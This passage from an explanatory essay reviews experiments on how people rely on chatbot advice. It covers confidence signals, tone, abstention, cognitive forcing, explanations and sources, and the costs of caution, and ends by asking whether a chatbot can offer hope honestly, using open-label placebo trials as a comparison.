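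We can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by picking one of each at random and checking how often the right one gets the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o scored between 75% and 78%, while people reading their explanations scored between 59% and 60%. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that their ordinary explanations didn't convey.

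Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without making them better at telling which were right. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not become more accurate. The questions were specialised and multiple-choice, and people who suspected an answer was wrong usually had no better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

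An AI's admission that it is unsure is more useful to someone who can get the answer another way. If Ruth's chatbot had told her it was unsure what her cold remedy contained, she could have read the box or asked a pharmacist.

An AI's response can be more persuasive in a neutral tone than in an emphatic one. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Some responses hedged, some were emphatic ("undoubtedly"), and some were neutral. The neutral responses moved people an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.2 for the emphatic ones and 10.6 for the hedged ones. Responses with more facts, figures and citations were also more likely to change people's minds.

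The researchers noticed that the language model they used wrote in the neutral tone by default. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so the experiment can't show whether tone and detail make wrong answers equally persuasive. Steyvers and colleagues' result for long explanations suggests that detail, at least, might have this effect.

It is better for a model to express accurate confidence than to sound less sure of everything. Warren and colleagues lean towards cautious confidence ratings, partly because people lost the most trust when an answer marked as high-confidence turned out to be wrong. But hedging too often has the same problem as putting a warning on every answer. Developers have to build accurate confidence into the model, because users can't supply it.

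### Declining to answer

A system can decline to advise on questions it is likely to get wrong, instead of expressing doubt about them. Researchers call this abstention. Fewer wrong answers then reach the user, however often the user follows advice. Suppose the adviser in our example declines 20 of the 200 questions, including 5 of the 10 it would have got wrong. On average, the user avoids following 4 wrong answers but misses 13.5 right ones they would have followed. This reduces total harm if following a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as missing a right one. Lowering trust in all the advice equally reduces total harm only if following a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm.

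The gain would be smaller if an AI's declining some questions made people ignore its good advice on others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They were never told whether they or the AI had been right.

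The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions they saw the message "No advice available". The researchers picked those two decisions at random, so whether the AI gave advice did not depend on how hard a question was. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone according to the same rules. The table shows how often people switched to its recommendation on those last two decisions.

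| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more willing to take advice. It may have made others slightly less willing, but that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, and it depended on how skilled people believed they were, not on how good their first choices were.

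Self-rated experts whose AI sometimes declined to give advice seem to have stayed open to its advice rather than gained new respect for it. When their first choice was poor, they took the advice 61% of the time early on and 67% later, while self-rated experts who always got advice went from 57% to 41%. Those whose AI sometimes declined also found the task less mentally demanding, and Wolczynski and colleagues think this explains why they stayed receptive. But the researchers estimate that the lighter mental load accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference.

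All of the AI's advice in this experiment was good, so we don't know whether the self-rated experts had become better judges of advice or only more willing to follow it. The experiment also tested how seeing an AI decline to answer affects users, but not how much they benefit when it declines the right questions. That benefit, like the benefit of expressing doubt, depends on how well the system can predict its own mistakes.

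If a chatbot declines to answer, someone like Ruth, who knows little about medicines, still has to decide what to do. She might guess, or ask a less careful chatbot. The first chatbot would help her more by referring her to a pharmacist than by replying "No advice available".

### Making people think first

Hospitals sometimes use checklists or deliberate pauses to stop doctors from settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them on people taking advice from a simulated AI, before chatbots based on language models were common.

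The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to ask for it.

When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing groups. The forcing groups chose the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI chose it in 49%, so forcing removed only part of the harm. On the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, the forcing groups followed wrong advice 26% of the time, compared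 with 30%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Over all the meals, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those meals. Forcing therefore reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 16 points and right advice by roughly 5. That ratio of about 3 is above the 1.9 needed when the loss from following a wrong answer is 10, so forcing seems to help people tell right advice from wrong, though the estimate is rough.

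The forcing designs protected people best, but people found them more complex on average (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and willingness to use the system also fell slightly, though these falls weren't statistically significant, so the average reaction was milder than the dislike Buçinca and colleagues emphasise. The evidence was clearer that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that judges its designs by user ratings could therefore choose the riskier ones.

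Forcing also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% in this group. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Answering a question before seeing the advice isn't enough protection against a persuasive chatbot. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone gave an answer before talking to the language model, and most people who disagreed with it still adopted its wrong answers. No group skipped the first answer, so people might have done even worse without it. The compulsory verification button in Liao and Sundar's health experiment comes closer to a test of cognitive forcing with a chatbot, though they tried it only on false claims.

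Thinking harder also can't supply missing facts. A useful forcing function would have required Ruth to type in the ingredients on the box before showing her an answer.

### Explanations, sources and training

An explanation gives users something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with a fictional chatbot's replies. Half of the replies were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

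| Theta's reply | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The negative figures mean that people followed more wrong answers than right ones. This is because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study. Explanations made people follow more right answers but also more wrong ones. Sources worked better, since they made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

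An explanation best helps people reject a wrong answer when it reveals the mistake. For example, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People still followed wrong answers with contradictions like this 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves.

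Sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer seem more credible, which is reassuring only if the links are good. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but one person Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed a chatbot's links to websites that didn't exist.

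Training could teach users which signs to look for. For example, people who watched the short video presenting language models as machines relied less on logically inconsistent answers. But people forget lessons over time, and they have to recall them at the right moment. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompts at the time of the decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases in advance. Immediate feedback on each answer also trains users, and it helped in the puzzle experiment, but ordinary users seldom get it.

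A course that shows people only a chatbot's mistakes might teach them to reject all of its advice. It would be more useful to teach them which questions a chatbot tends to get wrong, and what to check when they ask such a question.

### What does caution cost?

Even a method that helps users tell good advice from bad takes time. A 30-second wait with every answer would add 100 minutes over 200 questions. If the wait lowered the follow rate on wrong advice by 16 points, as forcing did in the meal experiment, a user who got 10 wrong answers among the 200 would follow 1.6 fewer of them. That is about an hour of waiting for each one avoided. With only 2 wrong answers, it would be more than five hours. The wait might be worth it for drug doses but not for film recommendations, so it makes sense to slow people down only when a mistake could do serious harm.

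Too much caution can also do harm directly. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists who dismissed an AI's advice were more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. A warning that made such doctors more sceptical could hurt their patients, even if it would have protected Ruth.

Making people warier of a chatbot's facts may also do harm when they use it for emotional support or to change a habit, because they may then expect less benefit from its exercises. In psychotherapy, the correlation between expectation and outcome is .18. If it were entirely causal, lowering a person's expectations by one standard deviation would reduce their improvement by 0.18 standard deviations. The true effect is probably smaller, but a discouraged user might give up on exercises that would have helped.

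### Can a chatbot offer hope honestly?

Doctors have long faced a similar problem with placebos, which seem to require deceiving the patient. In a 2010 study, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave some patients with irritable bowel syndrome pills that they openly described as placebos, and told them that placebos had helped people with the condition in earlier studies. After three weeks, 59% of these patients reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who got no pills but spent as much time with the staff.

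Anthony Lembo and colleagues ran a larger trial with 262 patients in 2021. Symptom scores fell by an average of 91 points on a 500-point scale among patients who knew they were taking a placebo, and by 52 among those who took nothing. They fell by 100 among patients who took a placebo but didn't know whether it was one, which was not significantly different from the 91-point drop.

These trials relied on patients' own reports, and patients who got no pills knew they were missing out. Some of the difference may therefore come from disappointment among those patients and politeness among the ones who got pills. Still, the results suggest that people can benefit from a hopeful explanation without believing anything false about what they are taking.

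A chatbot could encourage users to expect its exercises to help while warning them that it may get facts wrong. Before a course of exercises for low mood, it might tell users that many people feel better after doing them regularly, but that they should check anything it says about medicines with a pharmacist. The encouragement would have to be true, so the company would need evidence that the exercises work.

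A placebo gives no advice, so a patient can believe in it without being misled about anything else. But users who are hopeful about a chatbot may put more trust in everything it tells them, just as describing one as caring raised people's opinions of its advice. Researchers could test whether honest encouragement avoids this by giving it to half of a chatbot's users, including some wrong advice in the conversations, and measuring both how much people improve and how much of the wrong advice they follow.
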